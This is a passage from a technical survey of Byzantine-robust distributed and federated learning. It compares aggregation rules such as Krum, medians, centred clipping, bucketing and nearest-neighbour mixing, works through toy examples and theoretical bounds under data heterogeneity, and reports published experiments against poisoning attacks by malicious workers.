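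vᵢ(t) = β·vᵢ(t−1) + (1 − β)·gᵢ(t)

The server then applies its robust rule to the averages. With β = 0.99, each average draws mainly on the last hundred or so rounds. Independent batch errors largely cancel over that span, so the honest workers' values move closer together. A constant bias added by an attacker doesn't cancel, so the attacker must either shrink it or become an outlier. The workers must do the averaging before aggregation, because a server that only smooths its own output from round to round averages results that already contain the bias.

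In the ±1 example with batches of ten, momentum of 0.99 reduces the typical honest error from 0.31 to about 0.02, provided θ changes slowly and the server deals the data again each round. The attackers can then shift the median by less than 0.01. If the server deals the data only once, the workers keep lasting offsets of about 0.09, so the attackers can still shift the median by about 0.03 however strong the momentum is.

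Momentum also has a drawback, because it includes old gradients that were computed at earlier parameters. A larger β brings the honest workers' momentum vectors closer to one another but moves their average further from the current gradient. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) balanced these two effects in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*. They proved that, with a small enough learning rate and a β matched to it, the expected squared gradient falls towards zero at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds. The proof covers any f below n/2 and several aggregation rules, including the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and a variant of Krum.

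Variance reduction corrects for the stale gradients. At each step, the worker computes its batch's gradient at both the old and the new parameters and uses the difference to update its running average. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this improves the convergence rate from 1/√T to 1/T^(2/3). Making the squared gradient 100 times smaller then takes about 1,000 times as many rounds instead of 10,000, although each round needs two gradient computations. Two 2026 papers extend the approach. In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*, each worker smooths its running average a second time. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* applies robust aggregation of worker momentum to Muon, a newer optimiser.

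Farhadkhani and colleagues tested six robust rules on image classifiers against four attacks. In the comparison they highlight, with five Byzantine workers among 15 or 25, momentum of 0.99 brought all the rules close to the accuracy of training without attackers. Without momentum, an attack hidden in the noise could seriously reduce accuracy. Momentum did not help when the aggregation rule was weak.

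The evidence on centred clipping, a popular rule, is mixed. The server takes each worker's difference from its previous estimate, shortens any that exceed a set length, and adds the average to that estimate. Karimireddy and colleagues, who proposed the rule, found it the best in almost all their tests. In Farhadkhani and colleagues' tests with momentum of 0.99, it resisted the hidden attack but did much worse when attackers flipped labels, though it could do well at other momentum settings. Such differences between attacks are a reason to judge a rule by the attack under which it performs worst. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library that implements most of the rules described here, does this by recording the best accuracy a rule reaches under each attack and reporting the lowest of these.

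A defence based on history works only if the same workers remain Byzantine and the server can recognise workers from one round to the next. Karimireddy and colleagues note that their limit on memoryless rules applies to every algorithm if different workers can be Byzantine in each round. A server can track named machines in a data centre, but it has no past gradients to average for a phone that takes part only once.

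### MultiKrum and the best possible rule

Krum keeps only one gradient, so it loses the benefit of averaging many honest workers. Blanchard and colleagues therefore suggested MultiKrum, which averages several gradients with the lowest scores. In the example with two reports of +1,000, MultiKrum returns exactly the honest mean, −0.20, if it keeps eight gradients. Practitioners prefer MultiKrum to Krum, but there was little theory about it until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) derived bounds on its error in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They describe their result as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although Farhadkhani and colleagues had already proved a bound for an adapted version.

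Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule by κ*, the largest possible value of the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest mean, divided by the honest gradients' average squared distance from that mean. The maximum is taken over all sets of n gradients and all choices of n − f of them as the honest ones. Earlier papers gave upper bounds on this value without showing that they were the smallest possible, so comparing two rules by their bounds could mislead.

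No rule can have a κ* below f/(n − 2f). Suppose 90 of 100 workers send 0, the other ten send 1, and up to ten are Byzantine. If the 90 are the honest workers, their values have no spread, so a robust rule must return 0. But the honest group might consist of the ten workers that sent 1 and 80 of those that sent 0. Its mean is then 1/9, and returning 0 gives a squared error of 1/81, which is an eighth of the group's spread. The server receives the same values in both cases, so a robust rule must return 0 in both, and κ* is at least 1/8.

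For the same numbers, Bareilles and colleagues' formulas give these ranges:

| Rule, with n = 100 and f = 10 | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.125 | no general limit |
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| MultiKrum, averaging 90 gradients | 0.50 | 2.62 |

Krum is thus at least nine times worse than the theoretical minimum, and MultiKrum at least four times worse. MultiKrum's upper bound is much lower than Krum's, which matches its better performance in practice, but the ranges overlap, so the proofs don't yet show that MultiKrum is better in this case. Tight values for the two medians and the trimmed mean are still unknown, so we can't yet use κ* to determine which of the common rules is best.

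### Which guarantees depend on similar data

The limit of half the workers does not depend on how the data are divided. The bounds on κ* also hold for any set of gradients, but they are multiples of the honest workers' spread, so they are useful in practice only when that spread is small. For ten workers with two Byzantine, MultiKrum's κ* is at most about 4.4. With full shares of the ±1 numbers dealt at random, the honest spread is about 0.0086 and the error can't exceed about 0.2. With the numbers split by value, the spread is close to 1 and the bound rises to about 2, ten times the length of the correct gradient at θ = 0.

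The other guarantees require similar data outright. Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum assumes that all honest gradients in a round are drawn independently from one distribution centred on the true gradient. Yin and colleagues assume that all examples come from one distribution, though each worker may keep the same share throughout. The momentum results above assume that every honest worker's gradient is correct on average, which is only approximately true when each worker keeps a fixed share. A server that holds the data can make these assumptions nearly true by assigning large shares at random, and can reassign them when a fixed offset in a worker's gradient matters. A federated server cannot redistribute the workers' data, and when the data differ between workers, the same rules can discard honest gradients as outliers.

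## Why robust aggregation weakens when each worker keeps its own data

Robust aggregation rules rely on honest gradients forming a single cluster. In federated learning they may form several clusters, or none.

The ten workers again hold the ±1 numbers split by value, and all are honest, so six send θ − 1 in every round and four send θ + 1. The table compares the mean with four robust rules, set to tolerate two Byzantine workers where a rule needs that number.

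| Rule | Combined gradient | Where θ settles | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | θ − 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, two values off each end | θ − 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.009 |
| MultiKrum, averaging eight gradients | θ − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Coordinate-wise median | θ − 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Krum | θ − 1 | 1 | 0.32 |

A server using the median, Krum or MultiKrum ends up with a worse model than the untrained one at θ = 0, whose loss is only 0.02 above the minimum. The workers with −1 hold 40% of the data, but the median excludes their values because they are not in the middle. Krum does not select them because each has only three identical neighbours, while each +1 worker has five. Momentum can't help because these workers have no batch noise to average out.

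Even a majority of one worker can determine the result. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which an odd number of workers alternately hold +1 and −1. If 51 workers hold one value and 50 hold the other, the mean is almost zero, but the median and Krum return the majority's value.

### Two experiments on sorted digits

Karimireddy and colleagues then tested a small neural network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their test without attackers used the same imbalanced digits as an earlier test with a random split, in which Krum and both medians had come close to the mean. The most common digit was about 500 times as frequent as the rarest. This time they sorted the images by label and divided the sorted list equally among the workers. The main text gives 20 workers, though the appendix lists 24. With 20, about ten workers hold only the most common digit, five hold only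 the next most common, and two or three hold the seven rarest between them.

The other experiment used data in which every digit was equally common, and 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. These five carried out an attack that Karimireddy and colleagues call mimic, in which they all send copies of the same honest worker's message. To choose that worker, they observe the honest messages for about one pass through the data, find the direction in which these vary most, and pick the worker furthest out in that direction. The server could look for exact duplicates, but the attackers could add a little noise to avoid detection.

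The ±1 example shows why copying works. Suppose four honest workers hold +1 and four hold −1, so the correct θ is 0. If two attackers copy a +1 worker, the server receives six gradients of θ − 1 and four of θ + 1. θ then settles at 0.2 if the server uses the mean, but at 1 if it uses the median.

The table gives the network's accuracy on test images, averaged over three runs.

| Rule | No attacker, random split | No attacker, sorted split | Five copiers, random split | Five copiers, sorted split |
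|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.79% | 98.75% | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% | 90.36% | 37.33% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% | 93.16% | 91.53% |

Without attackers, Krum and the two medians lost between 8 and 17 percentage points on the sorted split. The two most common digits make up about 75% of the images and the three most common about 87%, so these accuracies are roughly what a network would get by learning only those two or three digits. Training with the mean reached 98.75% on the same split, so the rarity of the other digits isn't enough to explain the failure.

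The copying experiment ran for 600 steps instead of 4,500, which probably explains why even the mean scored lower. Copying hurt Krum most because each copy is a neighbour at distance zero. This gives the target a very low Krum score, and the server may then train mostly on one worker's data. The plain mean did better than Krum and both medians because five copies only raise the target's weight from 1/20 to 6/25. The mean still isn't safe, since an attacker facing it would send something much more harmful than a copy.

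Centred clipping lost little in either experiment. It shortens an unusual gradient instead of discarding it, so a minority still has some influence. But the operator must choose the length at which clipping starts, and the right length depends on how much the honest workers differ. In another test on sorted digits, the researchers' usual setting failed when they used momentum of 0.99 and the attackers flipped labels.

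Attacks that stay within the honest workers' spread also become stronger. In one, the Byzantine workers estimate the honest workers' mean and standard deviation, then send a value a fraction of a standard deviation from the mean. Karimireddy and colleagues used a fraction of about 0.25, which for full shares of the ±1 numbers gives a shift of 0.023 under the random split and 0.245 under the split by value. They found that momentum alone was not enough to protect the server on sorted digits.

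### Two explanations for the same messages

Better aggregation rules can prevent only part of this damage. A Byzantine worker may invent its data, so from here on the server's goal is to minimise the average loss over the honest workers only.

Suppose up to two of the ten workers are Byzantine, and the server again receives six gradients of θ − 1 and four of θ + 1 in every round. If two of the workers claiming +1 are lying, the honest workers are evenly divided and the best θ is 0. If two of the workers claiming −1 are lying, six honest workers hold +1 and two hold −1, so the best θ is 0.5. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must arrive at the same θ, which will be at least 0.25 away from one of the two answers.

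The server's best choice would be 0.25. The trimmed mean gives 0.33, which can be off by as much as 0.33, close to the smallest worst-case error any server could guarantee. The median gives 1, which can be off by as much as 1.

Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a general limit. For any algorithm, there is some set of workers for which the final loss exceeds its minimum by at least the order of δζ²/μ, where δ is again the Byzantine fraction and μ the curvature of the loss. They also give a similar limit for noisy gradients, δσ²/μ, which a server can avoid by keeping a record of past rounds. A record doesn't help the server avoid the first limit, because an honest worker with unusual data keeps sending unusual gradients, just as an attacker might, and seeing more rounds doesn't help the server tell them apart.

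### When workers' gradients differ in size

Karimireddy and colleagues' limit assumes that ζ² stays below a fixed bound for all parameter values. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues point out in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) that this assumption fails even for fitting a line. Suppose two workers fit y = θx by least squares. One has the single example x = 1, y = 0, and its gradient is θ. The other has x = 0, y = 1, and its gradient is always 0 because θ doesn't affect its prediction. The heterogeneity is θ²/4, which grows without bound as θ moves away from zero.

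They therefore use a condition that lets the heterogeneity grow with the average gradient. The honest workers satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every θ,

ζ² ≤ G² + B² · |∇L|²

where ∇L is the gradient of the honest workers' average loss. In the line-fitting example ∇L is θ/2, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, explain that G reflects the distance between the workers' best parameters, while B reflects differences in the scale of their gradients. When the ±1 numbers are split by value, the workers differ only in the way G measures. Every worker's loss has the same curvature, so B = 0, and G² = 0.96 when all ten are honest. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that if half the honest workers send C and the other half send −C, then G = C.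 This even split is the extreme case, because G never needs to be larger than C if no gradient is longer than C.

Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

The right-hand side is the breakdown point. It equals one half when B = 0 and falls as B grows. Below it, the algorithm's worst-case loss still exceeds the minimum by at least

(1/8μ) · G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

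The table shows the breakdown point for three values of B². The last two columns give the final factor in the error formula for 100 workers.

| B² | Breakdown point | Factor with 5 Byzantine | Factor with 9 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.063 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

When B² = 8, nine Byzantine workers make the unavoidable error nine times as large as five do, and with ten the error is unbounded.

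A small example shows where 2 + B² comes from. One honest worker has a steep loss with its minimum at some point z, and B² honest workers have flat losses, so they always send 0. The average honest gradient is the steep worker's gradient divided by 1 + B², and the heterogeneity is exactly B² times the square of that average. A Byzantine worker then imitates an honest worker with an equally steep loss and a minimum at 0. The server can't tell which of the two steep workers is honest, because the flat workers provide no evidence either way. Since z can be arbitrarily far from 0, the error can be arbitrarily large, even though only one of the 2 + B² workers is Byzantine.

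The full proof divides the workers into three groups. One group of f has steep losses with a minimum at z, another group of f has equally steep losses with a minimum at 0, and the remaining n − 2f have flatter losses with a minimum at 0. Either steep group could be the Byzantine one, and the workers send the same messages in both cases. At or above the breakdown point, the (G, B) condition allows the flatter losses to be almost flat and z to be arbitrarily far from 0. Below the breakdown point, the condition limits both the flatness and the distance, and the largest distance it allows gives the error formula.

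Allouah and colleagues also trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit. They added between one and nine Byzantine workers, which sent gradients with the sign reversed. The server mixed each gradient with its nearest neighbours, then combined the results using the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four methods failed once more than about a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. This is consistent with a breakdown point well below one half, though it doesn't show that every other method would fail.

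Known rules can also lose their guarantees before the breakdown point. Allouah and colleagues proved that, for a rule whose κ* is at most κ, gradient descent approaches a squared gradient of at most κG²/(1 − κB²) if κB² is below 1. For 100 workers with ten Byzantine, the theoretical minimum κ of 0.125 would allow any B² below 8, which matches the breakdown point. With Bareilles and colleagues' upper bound of 2.62 for MultiKrum, the guarantee holds only for B² below 0.38. Training also slows down as κB² approaches 1 in this analysis, but it is an open question whether every robust method must slow down this way.

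### What random assignment does to these limits

An operator that holds the data can make both G and B smaller. Suppose the variance of single-example gradients, S², satisfies a condition of the same form at every θ:

S² ≤ G₁² + B₁² · |∇L|²

If each worker receives m examples at random, the expected heterogeneity is about S²/m, so it satisfies the (G, B) condition with G² = G₁²/m and B² = B₁²/m. For example, if B₁² is 800, the breakdown point depends on m as follows.

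| Examples per worker | B² | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 10% |
| 400 | 2 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 48% |

The tolerable fraction approaches one half but never exceeds it. These figures are averages over random partitions at a fixed θ. The theorem requires the condition to hold for every θ at once, so the tolerable fraction could be somewhat lower for an unlucky partition.

Random assignment also reduces the error when the fraction of Byzantine workers is below the breakdown point. For the ±1 numbers with two Byzantine workers out of ten, B = 0 and the lower bound on the error is G²/24. If we use the heterogeneity of the whole dataset for G², the bound is 0.04 when the numbers are split by value and 0.0004 when they are split randomly.

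Reassigning the data every round helps further, because it turns the remaining differences between workers into noise. Ruan and colleagues proved that, in their analysis, worker momentum removes the lasting error caused by noise, but the error κG²/(1 − κB²) caused by heterogeneity is unavoidable with or without momentum. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* reports the same distinction between noise and heterogeneity for a different optimiser, with an error bound that contains a heterogeneity term that adjusting the learning rate or momentum cannot remove. Because federated workers keep their own data, that term remains unless their data happen to be alike.

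### How heterogeneity changes during training

The (G, B) condition takes G and B as given. In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) derived them from a model of the workers' data for regression. In their linear model, each honest worker has its own true parameters and draws τ fresh examples every round. The inputs have the same covariance at every worker, with features that are uncorrelated and on the same scale.

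Up to constants and logarithms, they show that the heterogeneity in a given round is at most the sum of three terms:

- the average squared distance between the workers' true parameters
- the average squared distance from the current model to those true parameters, divided by τ
- an error from noisy labels, also divided by τ

As training proceeds, only the distance between the true slope and the current model changes. Suppose two workers both have the true slope 3 and noiseless labels, but by chance the average squared input is 0.9 in one batch and 1.1 in the other. With squared-error loss, their gradients at θ = 0 are −5.4 and −6.6, which differ by 1.2. At θ = 2.9 they are −0.18 and −0.22, which differ by 0.04. Honest workers can therefore disagree a lot early in training and very little later, even though their data are no more alike.

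This changing term corresponds to B², and it shrinks in proportion to 1/τ. Training can therefore tolerate any fixed fraction of Byzantine workers below one half if the batches are large enough and the rule's κ is of the order of f/n. A larger κ requires larger batches. For some problems, then, the workers can reduce B by using more data, without sending any of it to the server. This is consistent with Allouah and colleagues' breakdown point, which describes the worst problem with a given B.

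Larger batches can't remove the differences between the workers' true parameters. Those differences leave an error that grows with κ, so robust aggregation remains less accurate when the members of a federation follow different patterns.

The assumptions about the inputs also matter. If every worker's inputs have the same covariance, every worker's expected loss has the same curvature, which rules out the combination of steep and flat losses behind the breakdown point. Differences in curvature then come only from small samples. For hospitals with different patients, or phones with different users, the losses may differ in curvature however large the batch. Toso and colleagues extend the analysis to some nonlinear models but again assume that all workers draw inputs from the same distribution. They leave fixed local datasets, reused in every round, to future work.

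### How much the worst case overstates the damage

The lower bounds show only that some harmful problem exists for each algorithm, and ordinary training may be much easier. Allouah and colleagues fitted a linear model with seven honest workers, each holding one distinct example, and three Byzantine workers. Training converged under all four attacks they tried, including copying. The older theory couldn't explain this because it assumes a fixed limit on heterogeneity, and no such limit exists for least squares in general.

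A fixed limit on heterogeneity can be misleading even if it exists, because it has to cover parameter values that training may never reach. For the digit classifier, Allouah and colleagues estimated heterogeneity at 101 points on a line between the trained model and a very distant one whose parameters all equal 10,000. The error bound based on the largest estimate was far higher than the one based on G and B. The comparison is rough because the points cover only one line and the distant end was chosen arbitrarily, but it shows that distant parameter values can strongly affect a worst-case bound.

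The newer bounds can still be too pessimistic. In a least-squares test with 20 honest workers, Allouah and colleagues' upper bound followed the general shape of the measured losses. But once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, the bound was higher than the loss before training began. Allouah and colleagues attribute this to loose constants in the proof.

Experiments have the opposite weakness, because they measure only the attacks someone thought to try. A server using Krum on sorted digits might look fairly safe until someone tests the copying attack. The true risk in an application therefore lies between the damage from known attacks and the worst case the theory allows, and the gap can be wide.

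Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the exact optimum despite Byzantine workers if the model has enough parameters to fit every honest worker's data at once. All the honest gradients are then zero at the same point, so G is zero, and so is the lower bound on the error. As training approaches that point, the honest gradients become more alike, so an attacker can deviate less from them without standing out. In their experiments, B² fell as they enlarged the network.

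Their proof requires B² to be below 1/(60cδ), where c depends on the aggregation rule. With 10% Byzantine workers and c = 1, B² must be below 1/6, whereas the breakdown point allows any value below 8. A larger model also can't fit contradictory data. If two hospitals label the same scan differently, no set of parameters fits both labels, so G stays above zero however large the network is.

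## Adapting aggregation to workers with different data

Some error is unavoidable when honest workers hold different data, but Krum and the two medians make it far larger than necessary. The simplest fixes keep the aggregation rule and change the inputs the server gives it.

### Averaging random groups

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing. In each round, the server

1. shuffles the n updates at random,
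2. cuts the shuffled list into groups of s and averages each group,
3. applies a robust rule, such as the median or Krum, to the group averages.

Suppose six honest workers send θ − 1, four send θ + 1, and s = 2. A pair with one worker of each kind averages to θ. The median of the five pair averages is θ in 20 out of 21 shuffles. In the other, no pair is mixed and the median is θ − 1, as it was without bucketing. With small steps, θ settles near 0.05 instead of 1, and the excess loss (the loss above its minimum) falls from 0.32 to about 0.012.

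If workers hold equal shares, the average of a group's gradients is the gradient on the group's pooled data. Bucketing therefore gives the server some of the similarity that random assignment would produce, without moving any data. The gain is much smaller, though: in the ±1 example, pairing reduces the expected heterogeneity from 0.96 to 0.43, while dealing the numbers at random reduces it to 0.0086.

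Bucketing also helps attackers, because one Byzantine update corrupts the average of its whole group. With 20 workers, two of them Byzantine, and s = 3, there are seven groups. The variance of the honest averages falls to about a third. But in 90% of shuffles the two Byzantine workers land in different groups and corrupt two of the seven averages, which raises the Byzantine share from 10% to 29%.

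| Group size s | Groups | Variance of honest averages | Largest Byzantine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | unchanged | 10% |
| 2 | 10 | 1/2 | 20% |
| 3 | 7 | 1/3 | 29% |
| 4 | 5 | 1/4 | 40% |
| 5 | 4 | 1/5 | 50% |

Groups of five are too large for any rule, because half the averages may be false. Karimireddy and colleagues' proof for Krum requires that fewer than a quarter of the averages be false, which limits the group size s to 2 here. Their proofs for the two medians allow s = 4.

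With bucketing, if the groups are as large as the rule can tolerate, the expected squared error of Krum or the geometric median is at most of the order of δρ², where δ is the Byzantine fraction and ρ² limits the expected squared distance between two honest updates. Without bucketing, the error can be of the order of ρ² however few attackers there are. Bucketing reduces this error bound because the operator can use larger groups when expecting fewer attackers. An operator who expects none can put all workers in one group, which gives the plain mean.

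### Averaging nearest neighbours

*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) replaces the random groups with nearest-neighbour mixing. For each update, the server averages the n − f closest updates, including the update itself. It then applies a robust rule to the n averages.

In the ±1 example with f set to 2, the eight nearest updates for each worker with +1 are six from +1 workers and two from −1 workers, so their average is θ − 0.5. For each worker with −1, they are four of each, so their average is θ. The median and Krum both return θ − 0.5, and the excess loss is 0.045. Bucketing did better here, but its result depended on the shuffle, while mixing gives the same result every time.

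Mixing works because the n − f updates nearest to an honest worker's update are the n − f honest updates with at most f replaced by Byzantine ones. A Byzantine update can replace an honest one only if it is closer to that worker's update, which limits how far it can pull the average.

Recall that κ is an upper limit on a rule's squared error, as a multiple of the honest updates' variance. Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most

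κ′ = 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

For Krum and the two medians used alone, κ can't fall below 1/3, even with a single attacker among thousands of workers. After mixing, κ shrinks in proportion to f/n, as the theoretical minimum does when attackers are few, but the constants are large. The table uses the group's bound for Krum, 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), with 100 workers.

| Byzantine workers | Bound for Krum alone | Bound for Krum after mixing | Minimum for any rule |
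|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.06 | 0.57 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 6.33 | 3.09 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 6.75 | 6.89 | 0.125 |

With ten Byzantine workers, the proof guarantees no improvement, so the evidence for mixing at such levels is experimental. The evidence for mixing with the trimmed mean is also experimental, since its κ already has the right order without mixing.

The server must compare every pair of updates, which takes on the order of n²·d operations for d parameters, as Krum does. It also needs each worker's individual update, while bucketing needs only the group averages.

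Allouah and colleagues raise two objections to bucketing. First, it reduces the variance only on average over shuffles. For any given shuffle, some set of updates keeps its full variance, as in the ±1 example when no pair is mixed, and such rounds give attackers their best opportunity. Second, bucketing raises the Byzantine share, which limits s to about n/2f. Mixing avoids both problems because it is deterministic and returns as many averages as there were updates.

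They compared the methods on handwritten digits, using 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and a highly skewed Dirichlet split (α = 0.1). Workers sent momentum vectors, and the attackers used five attacks. The table gives the accuracy under whichever attack did the most damage, averaged over five runs. Training without attackers reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
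| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing has the highest worst-case accuracy in every row, although these figures are the best reached at any point in training, which makes all the methods look better. The ranking is less clear for individual attacks. With the geometric median, bucketing beat mixing under three of the five attacks. When attackers reversed the sign of their updates, for example, bucketing reached 91.3% and mixing 86.3%.

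The set-up also puts bucketing at a disadvantage, because with four Byzantine workers out of 17, groups can have at most two members, and four of the nine averages may still be false. But bucketing also performed poorly with only two Byzantine workers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On a moderately uneven split (α = 1), under an attack hidden within the honest workers' spread, bucketing with either median ended near 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

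### Guessing the number of attackers

Mixing, Krum, the trimmed mean and the choice of group size in bucketing all need a value for f, which nobody knows in practice. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when the operator uses an estimate f̂ instead.

If f̂ is too low, the error may have no limit. A trimmed mean that discards three values from each end still averages in the fourth of four huge ones. If f̂ is too high, the damage is limited but unavoidable, because κ for the true number of attackers is at least

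f̂/(n − f − f̂)

For example, suppose nine of sixteen honest workers send 0, the other seven send 1, and the operator has prepared for seven attackers. The nine zeros could be the only honest updates, so the rule must return 0, although the true mean is 7/16. The squared error is 7/9 of the variance, which is the value the formula gives for f = 0 and f̂ = 7. Chen and colleagues also proved that Krum after mixing stays within a factor of 84 of this limit, so no rule can improve on how the error grows with f̂.

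They then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and a trimmed mean, both with no attackers and with four workers sending random noise in place of their models.

| Estimate f̂ | No attackers, α = 0.1 | No attackers, α = 10 | Four attackers, α = 0.1 | Four attackers, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
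| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one lowered performance by 43 percentage points on the very uneven split and 50 on the nearly even one. Overestimating by three lowered it by 11 and 2 points, respectively. When the number is uncertain, guessing high is therefore safer. Preparing for seven attackers when there were none lowered performance by 22 points on the very uneven split but only 2 on the nearly even one. A data-centre operator who assigns examples at random can thus use a wide safety margin with little loss, while a federation of dissimilar hospitals loses much more by overestimating.

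Random noise is a crude attack, and a trimmed mean that removes too few noisy values fails obviously. A subtler attack might do less harm when the operator underestimates how many values to remove, but the harm would also be harder to notice.

### Learning how much weight each worker deserves

Most robust rules either discard an update or treat it like any other. If the discarded workers held most of the examples of some class, equal weights for the rest leave that class under-represented. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, therefore let training choose the weights. Their method, FedLAW, looks for the model θ and weights wᵢ that minimise the weighted loss

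w₁·L₁(θ) + w₂·L₂(θ) + … + wₙ·Lₙ(θ)

where Lᵢ is worker i's loss. The weights sum to 1, none may be negative or exceed a cap, and only a set number of workers may have a weight above zero.

Each update of the model takes two exchanges. The workers first send their gradients, which the server combines using the current worker weights to build a trial model. The workers then report their loss and gradient at the trial model. The server raises the weight of workers whose original gradients agree with the weighted gradient at the trial model and lowers the weight of those reporting high losses. It then sets the smallest weights to zero, adjusts the rest to satisfy the constraints, and uses the new weights for the actual step. Parsa and colleagues argue that faster progress per update can make up for the extra exchange.

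The FedLAW experiments used 200 workers, 10% to 40% of them malicious, and five attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 40% malicious workers, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy when attackers changed labels, compared with 62.2% for the best alternative. When attackers reversed their gradients and the data was split more unevenly, the figures were 59.4% and 56.2%. FedLAW only matched the strongest alternatives against an attack that hid within the normal variation among honest workers. The comparison included bucketing with three aggregation rules but not nearest-neighbour mixing, so it doesn't show whether FedLAW or nearest-neighbour mixing is better.

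When honest workers disagree, minimising over the weights can favour a majority at the expense of a minority, because workers who agree with one another can reach a low loss together. In the ±1 example, suppose the cap is 1/8 and the weight is spread over eight of the ten honest workers. The weighted loss is lowest when those eight are all six workers with +1 and two with −1, which puts θ at 0.5. If the cap is 1/6, the +1 workers get all the weight and θ goes to 1, the same answer as the median. The tests on images suggest that this effect need not dominate in practice, but an operator who cares about unusual workers should check their losses separately.

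FedLAW also assumes that the same workers take part throughout training. Parsa and colleagues designed it for organisations such as hospitals and banks, and the weights typically settled within 20 rounds. If a phone takes part in only one round, the server doesn't have time to learn its weight.

### A small dataset at the server

Bucketing, mixing and learned weights all depend on comparing workers with one another, which fails once Byzantine workers are the majority. A server with a small trusted dataset can instead evaluate each update separately. The limit of one half on Byzantine workers then no longer applies, because it assumes that the server has only the workers' messages.

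Zeno (2019) and its successor Zeno++ (2020) take this approach. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, adapt the Zeno++ score as follows. If Δᵢ is the change worker i proposes to the parameters and ∇L₀ is the gradient on the server's data, then

scoreᵢ = −⟨Δᵢ, ∇L₀⟩ − ρ·|Δᵢ|²

The first term, a dot product, estimates how much the change would reduce the loss on the server's data. The second penalises long updates, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Zeno++ accepts updates that score above a fixed threshold. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes FLTrust (2021), in which the server gives each update a trust score based on the angle between it and a direction computed from the server's data.

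Suppose the server holds ten of the ±1 numbers, six +1s and four −1s, so its gradient is θ − 0.2. It accepts only updates that point the same way as its own step, and shortens any that are too long. Only upward changes pass while θ is below 0.2, and only downward ones pass while it is above. θ therefore stays close to 0.2 even if most workers are Byzantine. But if the server holds five of each number, θ stays near 0, whatever data the honest workers have. The filter also rejects honest workers. With the first sample, at θ = 0, it blocks all four who hold −1.

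This example has only one parameter, so the server's data determine the answer completely. In a large model, an update can agree with the server's direction overall and still include a lot that isn't in the server's data.

Mai and colleagues tested how poor the reference data can be. For EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, the server had 900 synthetic images in a cursive computer font, with some letter forms missing. For CIFAR-10, it had 900 photographs from another collection, none of them showing frogs, which are one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Training on these images alone gave at most about 22% accuracy.

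In each round, the server sampled 20 workers out of 450 (EMNIST) or 1,000 (CIFAR-10) and discarded the half with the lowest scores. It took the geometric median of the remaining updates, limited the length of the resulting step and trained the model briefly on its own images. Half the attackers reversed their updates and half trained on false labels. The table shows accuracy on EMNIST with a highly uneven split (α = 0.1). In runs where the server trained, its own loss had a weight of 0.1.

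| Server's method | No attackers | 30% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 85.0% | 81.5% | 4.8% |
| Geometric median and filter | 84.1% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| Geometric median and server training | 84.9% | 81.7% | 7.8% |
| All three | 83.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |

With 60% malicious workers, a typical sample has 12 attackers and 8 honest workers. A perfect filter would remove 10 attackers and leave an honest majority for the geometric median. The filter did not achieve this alone, but it worked when the server also trained on its own images. On CIFAR-10, this combination reached 44.6% accuracy with 60% malicious workers, well above guessing but far below the 71.4% that the geometric median achieved without attackers.

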